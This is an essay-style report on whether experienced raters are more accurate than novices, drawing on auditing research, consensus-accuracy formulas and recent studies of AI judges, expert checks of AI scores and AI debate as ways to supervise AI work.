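The lay raters had a simplified version of the trained raters' rubric, so they knew which behaviors to look for. Even so, the majority of them missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both trained raters had found. The model endorsed users' views more often when it answered as a friend than as a therapist, but laypeople rated the two kinds of answer about equally helpful. A reward model trained only on their preferences would probably do little to discourage endorsing.

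The two trained raters also had trouble identifying endorsing. Their agreement with each other was 0.40, about the same as the agreement between their average and the lay average. With only two raters and 60 answers, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The 30 instances they both found were probably the clearer ones, so laypeople may have missed an even larger share of the subtle ones. But if trained raters can't agree on the subtle ones, a developer can't be sure the laypeople were wrong.

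### What a rubric does to the gap

The evidence broadly suggests that experience is worth paying for when raters must notice what is relevant or missing, and worth less when someone has already listed the facts. Raters needed little experience for payroll cases with six stated facts, while students did badly when they had to recall possible errors themselves. Bonner's juniors are a partial exception, because they had a list and still disagreed about how much each item mattered, so a list helps only those novices who know how to use it.

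A rubric with fixed weights would have solved the juniors' problem, because it specifies how much each item counts. The rater still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. A student can check as well as an audit partner whether an answer puts misclassified attorney fees at $23,500.00, but may not be able to tell whether a revenue forecast rests on sound reasoning. Chi and colleagues' lay raters had similar trouble recognizing endorsing, even though the rubric named it.

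Accounting firms seem to believe that written methods can replace some experience. In *Staffing Assignments for Judgment-Oriented Audit Tasks*, Prawitt (1995) asked audit managers whom they would assign to tasks requiring judgment. Managers at firms with structured methods chose less experienced auditors than managers at unstructured firms did, both to do the work and to review it. Managers assigned more experienced people in more complex settings. These choices show whom managers considered acceptable, but not whether the less experienced auditors did the work equally well.

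With a rubric, much of the expertise is also needed earlier, when someone has to think of the criteria. In the GAUGE benchmark, senior analysts built much better valuation models than juniors, who did much better than students. The benchmark tested building the models rather than rating them, but writing a rubric probably requires much of the same knowledge.

It would therefore make sense to have experienced professionals write the rubric, then have both professionals and juniors apply it to a few dozen answers. Juniors can then take over the criteria on which their verdicts match the professionals'. The professionals should keep the rest and occasionally read whole answers without the rubric to look for problems it doesn't cover.

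### When seniority is the answer key

Like most of the research, this kind of trial treats the professionals' verdicts as correct. Bonner scored auditors' choice of cues against an answer key drawn from textbooks, professional standards and firms' manuals, and experienced auditors checked the key in pilot tests, so the score isn't an independent measure of accuracy. The weighting experiment had no answer key and measured only agreement. Bonner defends this on the grounds that many audit judgments have no objective answer, but agreement can't reveal a mistake that experienced auditors share.

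Novices sometimes match another reasonable standard better than experts do. Kumar and colleagues used one dataset that included ratings by the people who had asked for support. On six of its nine questions, the crowd agreed with these support seekers more than the experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the support seekers may both have been generous raters. Still, developers have some reason to ask laypeople whether users feel understood, though they should ask experts whether a reply follows good counseling practice.

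Experience can make a judgment less logical. In 1986, Frederick and Libby told auditors about a weakness in a company's controls and asked how likely various accounting errors were. Experienced auditors knew which errors such a weakness tends to cause, and they judged two of these errors more likely to occur together than either was to occur at all. That is impossible, because every case with both errors is also a case with each of them. Inexperienced auditors made this mistake with only one of the two errors. Grading them by their agreement with the experienced auditors would have penalized their more logical answers.

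## Does agreement among experts show that they are right?

The experienced auditors in Frederick and Libby's experiment made the same mistake, and a measure of consensus would have scored them higher for it. Auditing researchers such as Morton and Felix knew that consensus could mislead, but often used it as a substitute for accuracy because audit ratings can rarely be checked against an outcome. Even an audit failure is weak evidence about whether a single rating was right, since an unusually clever fraud may get past strong controls. A company with weak controls may also have honest staff and accurate accounts.

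### Einhorn's argument

Buckless used consensus to measure the accuracy of his auditors' risk ratings. He cited Einhorn's 1974 argument that consensus is necessary for expertise, because people who measure the same thing well should get similar results. If one auditor rates a payroll system 2 and another rates it 8, at least one has misjudged it.

Some professions may fail this test. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) compared wine judges with professionals in six other fields, including auditing and medicine. The wine judges' consensus and consistency were substantially lower on average, and Ashton found little support for regarding them as experts.

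A formula shows how far Einhorn's argument goes. Suppose that all raters are equally accurate, with a correlation of a between their ratings and the truth. Everything else that affects their ratings is error, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of c. Then

consensus = a² + (1 − a²) × c

Very accurate raters have to agree. If two raters each have an accuracy of 0.95, their consensus can't fall below about 0.80, even if their errors are exact opposites. But two raters with an accuracy of 0.6 could have a consensus of zero. In a large group of equally accurate raters, errors can't all be opposites of each other, so average consensus can't fall far below the square of their accuracy. The 30 auditors in Reckers and Taylor's experiment had a consensus of 0.155, so if they were equally accurate, their accuracy was at most about 0.43.

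Low consensus is a bad sign for a group, but individual members may still be excellent. Shanteau, a psychologist who studies expertise, notes that decision researchers often seem perplexed when experts disagree, although people have historically viewed disagreement as necessary.

Disagreement can even make a panel better. If two raters each have an accuracy of 0.6 and their errors are independent, their consensus is only 0.36, but the average of their ratings has an accuracy of 0.73. If the same raters have a consensus of 0.80, they mostly repeat each other's errors, and the average has an accuracy of 0.63. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with their colleagues may therefore make the panel worse.

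High consensus is also compatible with almost any level of accuracy. Ashton's payroll auditors had a consensus of 0.70. If their errors were independent, their accuracy would have been √0.70, or 0.84. If their errors correlated at 0.5, it would have been 0.63. If they correlated at 0.7, shared errors would have accounted for all of the agreement, and accuracy would have been zero.

### Why larger panels don't remove shared errors

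The case for averaging ratings assumed that each rater's error is independent, so that k raters reduce the variance of the error to 1/k. Suppose instead that each rater's error has a variance of s² and any two errors have a correlation of c. The error of the mean is the sum of the k errors divided by k. To get its variance, add the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, each of which is c·s², and divide by k²:

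[k·s² + k(k − 1)·c·s²] / k² = s²(c + (1 − c)/k)

As k grows, (1 − c)/k shrinks toward zero but c stays the same, so the variance never falls below c·s². This table shows the error variance as a share of one rater's when c = 0.3.

| Raters | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 | Equivalent number of independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
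| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 3.3 |

Increasing the panel from 10 raters to 100 costs ten times as much and removes about a sixth of the remaining error variance. A panel of this kind, however large, reduces error variance no more than 3.3 independent raters would.

Agreement statistics don't reveal the problem because they count shared errors as part of what the raters are measuring. Suppose that 50% of the variation in one expert's ratings comes from the truth, 15% from errors that all the experts share, and 35% from the expert's own errors. Shared errors are 15/50 of all error, so c is again 0.3. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 100 such experts has a reliability of 0.99, but its accuracy is 0.87. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn the shared errors as thoroughly as the truth.

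Small panels often do nearly as well as large ones in forecasting. Ashton and Ashton (1985) cite research suggesting that averaging a few forecasts provides much of the gain in accuracy that averaging can achieve. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They conclude that consulting many experts isn't worthwhile in many cases. That may be because the first few are already nearly right, or because all the experts make the same mistake.

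When outcomes are known, a researcher can tell whether experts agree because they are right or because they share the same errors. Broomell and Budescu describe people who predicted a publication's yearly advertising pages, with an average consensus of 0.60. This seems to be the *Time* magazine task from the lens model research, in which the staff's accuracy was 0.75. If so, the formula for consensus gives an error correlation of only (0.60 − 0.75²) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.09, which means that nearly all of the staff's agreement came from being right.

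### When auditors agreed on a guess

In some industries, agreement among auditors is a sign of accuracy only when they have enough experience in that industry. Davis et al. (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, had auditors estimate how often accounting errors occur in manufacturing, natural resources and banking. In manufacturing, more agreement went with more accuracy among all the auditors. In natural resources, this held only for auditors with more than 12 months' experience in the industry, and in banking only for those with more than 36 months'.

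The less experienced auditors seem to have based their estimates for the other two industries on what they knew about manufacturing. Since they all made much the same guess, they agreed with each other, but their estimates were inaccurate. Davis et al. warn that substituting high consensus for accuracy may make audits inefficient or, worse, ineffective.

These auditors' mistake would have been harder for a developer to detect than the juniors' in Bonner's experiment. The juniors had no common rule for analytical risk, and their low consensus of 0.17 was a sign of the problem. Auditors who all apply a manufacturing rule to a bank would pass an agreement check. If a developer hires three general accountants to rate a chatbot's answers about insurance reserves, they could also agree because they all apply the same wrong rule.

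Experienced professionals can share habits too. Buckless found that experienced auditors added up risks that the auditing standard multiplies. This made them more cautious than the standard's formula requires, and it isn't obvious that the formula is the better guide.

### A possible blind spot about staff

Auditors may also underestimate how many errors come from poorly trained or overstretched accounting staff. Buckless describes a 1987 study in which Haskins asked auditors at Big Eight firms how much influence each of 48 factors should have on a particular client's control environment. They gave low ratings to personnel factors, such as the training of the client's employees.

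Yet personnel problems were one of the main causes of errors in real audits. Hylas and Ashton (1982) collected details of 281 errors, including their causes, from 152 auditors at one large firm. Kreutzfeldt and Wallace (1986) collected similar information on 260 audits, also from one large firm. In both studies, more than a third of the errors came from personnel problems, such as insufficient knowledge of accounting. The British study *Auditor Detected Errors and Related Client Traits* covered 647 errors reported by managers at six firms, who often noted personnel problems as well. These problems were more closely related to the size of an error than to whether it overstated or understated the accounts.

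If Haskins's auditors had written a rubric for an AI that assesses control risk, they would probably have given few points for checking whether the bookkeepers were competent. Other auditors who also undervalued competence would have approved the rubric.

This comparison is suggestive but has several weaknesses. Low average ratings don't show that the auditors agreed, and Haskins found that ratings varied with an auditor's firm, office and experience. A common cause of errors can also be a poor warning sign, because knowing about undertrained staff won't help an auditor decide where to look if they are just as common at companies with few errors. The auditors who reported the errors also named the causes, and "personnel problems" is broad enough to cover most bookkeeping mistakes.

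Buckless suggests the ratings may have been low because Haskins asked about a whole client instead of a specific audit objective. This explanation seems doubtful, because poor training can affect all of a company's records and should matter at least as much for the whole client as for a single objective.

A more serious problem is that the studies include only errors that auditors found. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* points out that such studies assume either that few errors go undetected or that the undetected ones have the same characteristics as the detected ones. If auditors spot clumsy mistakes more easily than concealed fraud, the studies will exaggerate the role of untrained staff, and the auditors' low ratings may have been closer to the truth than the error records.

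### Checking experts against outcomes

Bankruptcy is one of the few outcomes in accounting that anyone can verify, and researchers have used it to test both loan officers and auditors. Auditors face a similar question at work because they must give readers of the accounts a "going-concern warning" if there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business.

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of these warnings because most companies survive. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies fail within a year. An auditor who never issues a warning is right about 98% of the companies. Another auditor issues warnings for 60 companies, 12 of which fail. This auditor misjudges 48 survivors and 8 failures, and so is right about only 94.4% of the companies, but identifies 12 failures that the first auditor missed. An experiment can avoid this problem by including as many failures as survivors,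 but then participants see a much higher share of failures than they would at work.

Warnings can also change the outcome. Lenders may withdraw credit from a company after reading one, which makes the warning look correct. Or its managers may raise new money because of the warning, which makes it look like a false alarm.

Inspectors can review finished audits without waiting for a company to fail. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, reviews the files of selected audits. Its inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the opinion, so the accounts may be right or wrong whether or not the inspectors find a deficiency. They also choose some audits because they seem risky, so the share with deficiencies isn't an error rate for the whole profession. Since the inspectors are accounting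 professionals, an inspection is closer to a careful second rating than to an independent outcome.

Forecasts of company earnings provide a clearer test because they can be checked against actual earnings at the end of the year. Dreman and Berry review several studies of forecasts by analysts and company managers. In one study, both groups had an average error of more than 10% and tended to predict earnings that were too high. Across four studies, managers' average error was 14.5%. Averaging more analysts' forecasts or comparing them with managers' forecasts would not have corrected the optimism, because both groups tended to err in the same direction.

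A developer can run a small test of experts' accuracy by mixing in some questions with known answers, such as accounts from companies whose errors have since come to light. The developer could also use the results to decide how much weight to give each expert. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) explain in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that any method that ignores experts' performance assumes that differences between them are random and don't last. If some experts are persistently better, giving them more weight should help. Weighting can't correct an error that all the experts share, but the known answers would reveal it.

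### Training on past decisions instead of ratings

Some institutions have kept records of their experts' decisions for decades. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained AI models on such records instead of on new ratings. The models had to judge research ideas, which rarely have a right answer that anyone can check in advance.

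They sorted published articles in eight social sciences into four tiers by the journal's standing, from "exceptional" for top journals to "limited" for the lowest group. They reduced each article to a short pitch with only the research question and theory, removing the methods, results, authors and journal. Raters and models then guessed the tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

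In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members each rated eight pitches. Their kappa was 0.047, which is close to chance and lower than the average of 0.17 that Gong and colleagues cite from 48 earlier studies of peer review. But Krippendorff's alpha, which counts near misses as smaller disagreements, was 0.307. The editors roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

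| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| 11 leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual junior researchers | 31.7% |
| Individual editors | 36.2% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of editors | 41.6% |
| Models trained on past publications | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The majority figures leave out ties, which occurred on 31 of the 120 pitches among the editors and 17 among the juniors. Each pitch had about 21 ratings from juniors and only three from editors, yet the two majorities were about equally accurate. If the juniors' errors had been independent, combining so many ratings should have made their majority much more accurate. Either the juniors shared misconceptions about what top journals want, or the pitches left out information that nobody could guess.

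An editor's career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy, so a developer who selected raters by these traits would not have found more accurate ones.

Gong and colleagues trained small, cheap models on about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field, each consisting of a pitch and its tier. One of the models cost about $10 per field to train. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models were more confident when they were right, and they averaged 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues therefore propose using them to sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to human reviewers.

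The comparison with the editors favors the models, however, because the management models had seen 4,479 pitches labeled with the tiers that the researchers had assigned to journals, while the editors had to work out the boundaries between tiers themselves. When the task was to pick the better of two pitches, which doesn't depend on those boundaries, a trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time. The untrained version was right 76.0% of the time, and another untrained model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 77.3% of the time. So the untrained models could rank ideas fairly well, and much of what training added was probably knowledge of how the tiers worked.

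The models may also have learned which topics each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues argue against this because untrained models performed close to chance, and they think those models would have done better if superficial features revealed the tier. But an untrained model doesn't know which features go with which tier, and it could learn this in training. When the researchers shortened the pitches, one small model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had apparently relied on details of the wording or framing. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

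The main objection is that a journal's decision is itself an expert judgment. Gong and colleagues call the tiers an imperfect substitute for quality and acknowledge that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work over novel ideas and for a field's dominant schools of thought. Combining the judgments of thousands of reviewers can average out their individual quirks but not the errors they share, and the same is true of a panel of 100 raters. The tiers can't show whether a neglected idea was good, so a model could match the journals' decisions perfectly and still reject the best ideas.

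Standards also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 rated 46.7% of the newer pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The older standard was more lenient, and the model trained on it labeled about 50% too many pitches "exceptional". Developers would need to keep retraining such models, and each update would copy whatever the institution currently favors.

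An accounting firm could try the same approach with its own files, for example by training a model on the entries that reviewers corrected. The firm would get thousands of real decisions without paying anyone for new ratings. But the files contain only the errors that somebody caught, so the model would learn to check what the firm's auditors already check. For example, it would not learn to check whether a client's bookkeepers are competent if the auditors seldom do so themselves.

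## Can experts supervise AI that works at their own level?

A firm that trains a model on its auditors' past corrections still needs people to check the model's work, and their time is scarce. Many developers now have AI judges rate most answers and ask experts only to check the judges. This relies on experts recognizing good work, which becomes harder when the AI works about as well as they do.

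### How often AI judges agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates were compared, the judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. The median kappa was 0.78 in ten studies that reported it.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree. Suppose three experts split on 40% of yes/no questions. A judge that flips a coin will match at least one of them on all of those questions and on half of the rest, for a total of 70%, but it will match the majority only 50% of the time.

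A judge can also do well on ordinary material and badly on material that contains errors. Li and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

In one hospital study, AI judges' scores were closer to those of a panel of doctors than other doctors' scores were. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, had pairs of specialists agree on diagnoses for 300 patients at a hospital in Johannesburg. Each pair then scored an AI model's diagnosis of the same patient from 1 to 5. A jury of three AI models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the same diagnoses, and a second human panel rescored 30 of them.

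| Quality scored | Rank correlation with main panel: AI jury | Rank correlation: second panel | Kappa with main panel: AI jury | Kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury's lead is large in rank correlation but small in kappa, especially for diagnosis and safety. Differences in leniency don't affect rank correlation, and the jury's scores averaged about a point lower than the main panel's. Bassett and colleagues later adjusted the jury's scores to match the panel's scale.

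The second panel's results are also imprecise. Its correlation of 0.40 for diagnosis is based on only 30 cases and could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. Its members saw only the main panel's conclusions and the AI's, not the patients' records. The AI jury didn't see the records either, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it doesn't show how well a second pair of doctors would have done with all the information the main panel had.

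### Why a judge can beat experts at agreeing with experts

An average contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose that an AI judge is exactly as good as an expert, and that any two raters, human or AI, have a correlation of r. The average of m judges then correlates with the average of k experts at

r / √( [(1 + (m − 1)r) / m] × [(1 + (k − 1)r) / k] )

Suppose the scores of any two raters, whether judges or experts, have a correlation of 0.50. A single judge then has a correlation of 0.61 with the average of three experts, and the average of three judges has a correlation of 0.75 with that same average. A developer who compared this 0.75 with the 0.50 between two experts might conclude that the judges were better, although all the raters are equally good. The jury's scores in the hospital study were averages of three models' scores, so averaging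 probably explains some of the jury's lead.

An AI judge can also differ less from experts than they differ from each other by giving a score in the middle of their range. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from the Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Three AI judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. On this answer, the examiners' scores differed from each other by an average of 4.7 points, while the AI judges' differed from the examiners' by only 2.8.

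But no examiner thought the answer deserved a middling score. The one who gave it a 1 objected that it had left out the decisive section of the law. The AI judges noticed the same omission but considered the reasoning acceptable. Their closeness to the average doesn't show how much the omission should have lowered the score. This was a single answer, and probably an extreme one, but any judge that avoids extreme scores will also be close to the average when experts are divided.

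### Grading GDPval and HealthBench

On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, the automated grader agreed with experts slightly less often than experts agreed with each other (66% against 71%). Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes the benchmark's developers as saying they "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders".

AI judges seem to do better with the written criteria of the medical benchmark HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 grades responses to the benchmark's 5,000 scenarios using 48,000 criteria. It agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

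That standard is lower than it sounds. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five AI judges on 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had already graded. The physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a program that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, almost as often as two physicians agree with each other (about 78%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero for the program and about 0.38 for the physicians.

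*MAM-AI* therefore looked separately at the criteria physicians had marked as met and those they had marked as unmet. The larger open models agreed with physicians almost perfectly on the first group but did badly on the second, which contains the faults a judge is supposed to find. GPT-5 was too strict instead, marking nearly 19 percentage points fewer criteria as met than physicians did. A developer who used a lenient judge to train a medical chatbot would reward many answers that doctors would mark down, even though the judge's overall agreement with doctors looked good.

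HealthBench Professional, the newest version of the benchmark, makes it harder to treat doctors as the upper limit on performance. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had physicians in the relevant specialty answer each task, with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4, running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, still scored higher than the physicians. In the original HealthBench, physicians could improve on answers from older models but not on those from newer ones.

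### How consistent AI judges are

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model can rate the same item differently from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open models rate the same items three times with identical instructions and settings. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. When they compared chatbot conversations, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

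Switching off the randomness did not make the judges more accurate. The table shows the average of each model's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so that both groups count equally.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

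A judge with no randomness gives the same answer every time, even when it is wrong. Taking the majority answer from three runs of one judge helped a little.

These models were fairly small, and stronger ones seem more consistent. Bassett and colleagues ran their jury 30 times on each of three diagnoses, and the scores varied by about a tenth of their average. But in some cases the runs split evenly between a 3 and a 4. Three diagnoses are too few to estimate how often this happens.

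### Whether experts notice planted errors

If AI judges do most of the rating, experts have to notice when a judge is wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 people who had teaching experience. They scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw an AI judge's scores and explanations, recorded how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

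The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that any scores had been changed. After dropping unsuitable cases, they had 26 altered scores, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh.

The raters disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time, and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 51% of the overly generous scores and 40% of the overly harsh ones. Bigger errors were easier to catch:

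| Size of planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The raters missed nearly half of the four-point errors, even though an error that large on a five-point scale turns the worst possible score into the best or the reverse.

Suppose that 100 of an AI judge's 1,000 scores are wrong. At these rates, a rater would object to 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the correct ones. Only about a third of the objections would be right, and the rater would miss the other 56 errors. A developer could have a senior expert check every objection, but that wouldn't find the missed errors.

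However, the AI's errors seldom misled the raters. They revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 of 312 ratings, moved toward the false score. Scoring each video before they saw the AI's opinion probably protected them. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial from 2023 in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI showed visual explanations.

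The AI's unaltered scores also seemed to help. After the raters saw them, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. But no control group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the raters' original scores as the standard, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. They consider the rise in alpha independent evidence that the AI helped, but 12 people who have all seen the same score will tend to agree more, whether or not that score is right.

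The AI detected at least one error that all 12 raters missed. A biology video put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and every rater accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the AI may have detected something the raters overlooked.

It's hard to know whether professionals would catch more errors in their own fields. The raters were not necessarily specialists in the videos' subjects, and some of the qualities are matters of opinion, so accountants checking a reconciliation might do better. But the researchers left out errors that viewers could recognize only with knowledge from outside the video, which are the kind developers mainly hire experts to catch.

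### Law professors who preferred AI answers

Experts may also prefer AI work to their colleagues' work when they don't know who produced it. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 professors of contract law from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions that first-year students might ask during office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40.

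The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. All 16 professors favored the AI, and the least enthusiastic chose it 56% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The rate varied from 1% to almost 40% between individual professors, so some of the human answers must have been quite poor.

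In the study, these professors found the AI's short answers more useful than their colleagues'. They preferred its answers by similar margins on questions about the facts of a case, hypothetical cases and policy questions. Professors whose own answers did well were no more likely than others to prefer a human answer. If the AI's answers had contained subtle flaws that only the best professors could see, we would expect those professors to reject them more often.

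But the study doesn't show that the AI's answers were correct, because nobody checked them against an independent standard. The professors aimed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and were not supposed to do any research, so the result is little evidence of how the AI would compare with a careful legal memo. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part. The researchers had asked the AI to keep to the length of typical human answers. Longer answers still won more often, but length and other features of style explained only part of the AI's lead.

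Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more often than a common preference for AI answers would produce. If each professor independently chose the AI 75% of the time, two of them would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of comparisons. They actually agreed on about 77% for policy questions but only about 65% for hypothetical cases and questions of doctrine, so the evidence is weaker for those two categories. Salinas and colleagues compared actual with expected agreement question by question and found signs of a shared standard in every category.

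The agreement on policy questions is interesting because these questions have no single right answer. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that two opposing arguments can both be good. In such a field, the opinion of other experts may be the best standard. But when an accountant asks how to record a lease, a persuasive answer can be wrong.

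The researchers also used an AI judge, Llama-4 Maverick, to rank newer models. It matched the professors' majority choice about as well as the closest-matching professor did, and it ranked every AI model above the human instructors. But the professors preferred AI answers so often that a judge could match many of their choices just by favoring AI. The comparison is therefore a better test of whether the judge can tell AI answers from human ones than of whether it can tell a good AI answer from a slightly better one.

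### Letting programs check what they can

When experts no longer clearly outperform a model, a developer can rely less on the experts' overall impressions. The simplest way is to use ordinary software to check anything with a definite answer, as the valuation benchmark GAUGE does for about half of its items.

Experts still have to decide what the program should accept, and they make mistakes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example from software, where automatic tests decide whether code works. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 coding problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 that seemed sound. A later audit of 138 of those 500, which OpenAI's o3 model often failed, still found faulty tests, including some that could reject correct solutions.

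Such faults matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the tests are faulty. If a weak model fails half of its tasks, most of its failures are genuine, but if a strong model fails only 6%, most of its failures may come from the tests. Developers should have experts look at the tasks a strong model fails before concluding that it needs more training.

Software also helps experts least with judgment, where they need the most help. The AI agents tested on GAUGE did much better on mechanical items than on items that required judgment.

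### Dividing the work into smaller questions

Narrower questions, which helped auditors agree, seem to help AI judges too. Li and colleagues describe a study in which an AI judge checked 13,290 separate statements from summaries of hospital stays and reached 89% agreement with experts. In another study, which used more subjective criteria for mental-health counseling, agreement was 73%. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work into narrower questions.

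Dong and colleagues ran a cleaner test. Their AI judge normally uses three agents. One watches the video and lists its contents and possible errors, another scores factual accuracy and coverage, and the third acts as the intended student. When they replaced all three with a single request to the same model, the average error stayed at 0.55 points. However, the single judge avoided the top score, and its scores were closer together.

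Dividing the task didn't make the AI's scores more accurate, but it did give the human checker a list of errors to compare with the video. A teacher who doubts a score can use the list to find the right moment. An accountant could do similar checks if an AI linked every figure in a report to its source document.

This makes omissions the main weakness. Checking 50 statements one by one shows whether each is true, but not whether the report left out something it should have included. An AI judge's quality can also vary between criteria. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of five AI judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. A developer would have to test a judge on each type of question before relying on it.

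### AI critiques

An AI can also look for faults and leave the decision to the expert, and its critiques may be better than another human expert's. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard study of feedback on unpublished research papers. Former journal editors, who didn't know who had written each review, preferred the AI's reviews to those of well-paid experts in a large majority of cases. An AI judge did too. *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the judge was GPT-5.5 and the reviews it favored came from Claude, a different company's model.

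These results are promising because an expert who receives a list of possible faults only has to check whether each is real. But the study measured which review people preferred and didn't follow the papers to publication, so it can't show whether authors who used the AI's reviews produced better papers.

Bokov and colleagues summarize three randomized clinical trials that tested more directly whether AI advice improves experts' work. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

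That last result weakens the case for expert supervision, because if physicians added much by checking the AI, the two together should have beaten the AI alone. The physicians may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes but overruled it about as often when it was right. An expert with the catch and false-alarm rates from the teaching experiment would do the same if the AI were wrong in about one case in five.

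### Debate between AIs

In a debate, AIs argue for different answers and criticize each other's arguments. The hope is that a human judge can recognize a mistake once an opponent points it out, even one the judge would never have found alone.

Recent medical studies mostly test a different version, in which AI models discuss a case until they reach a joint answer. Bokov and colleagues built such a system for second opinions. A model plays up to five specialists, who each write an opinion and then vote on a joint report for up to five rounds. Across eight models and 190 published cases, the joint reports scored higher than the lead specialist's original opinion on all five shared criteria.

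The discussion itself may not explain the gain, because an AI judge did the scoring and the joint report took far more computation than a single opinion. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that debate may have a considerably smaller advantage over one model answering repeatedly with the same total computation. Another 2026 study found that pressure to agree can suppress a minority that is right, a danger human audit teams also face.

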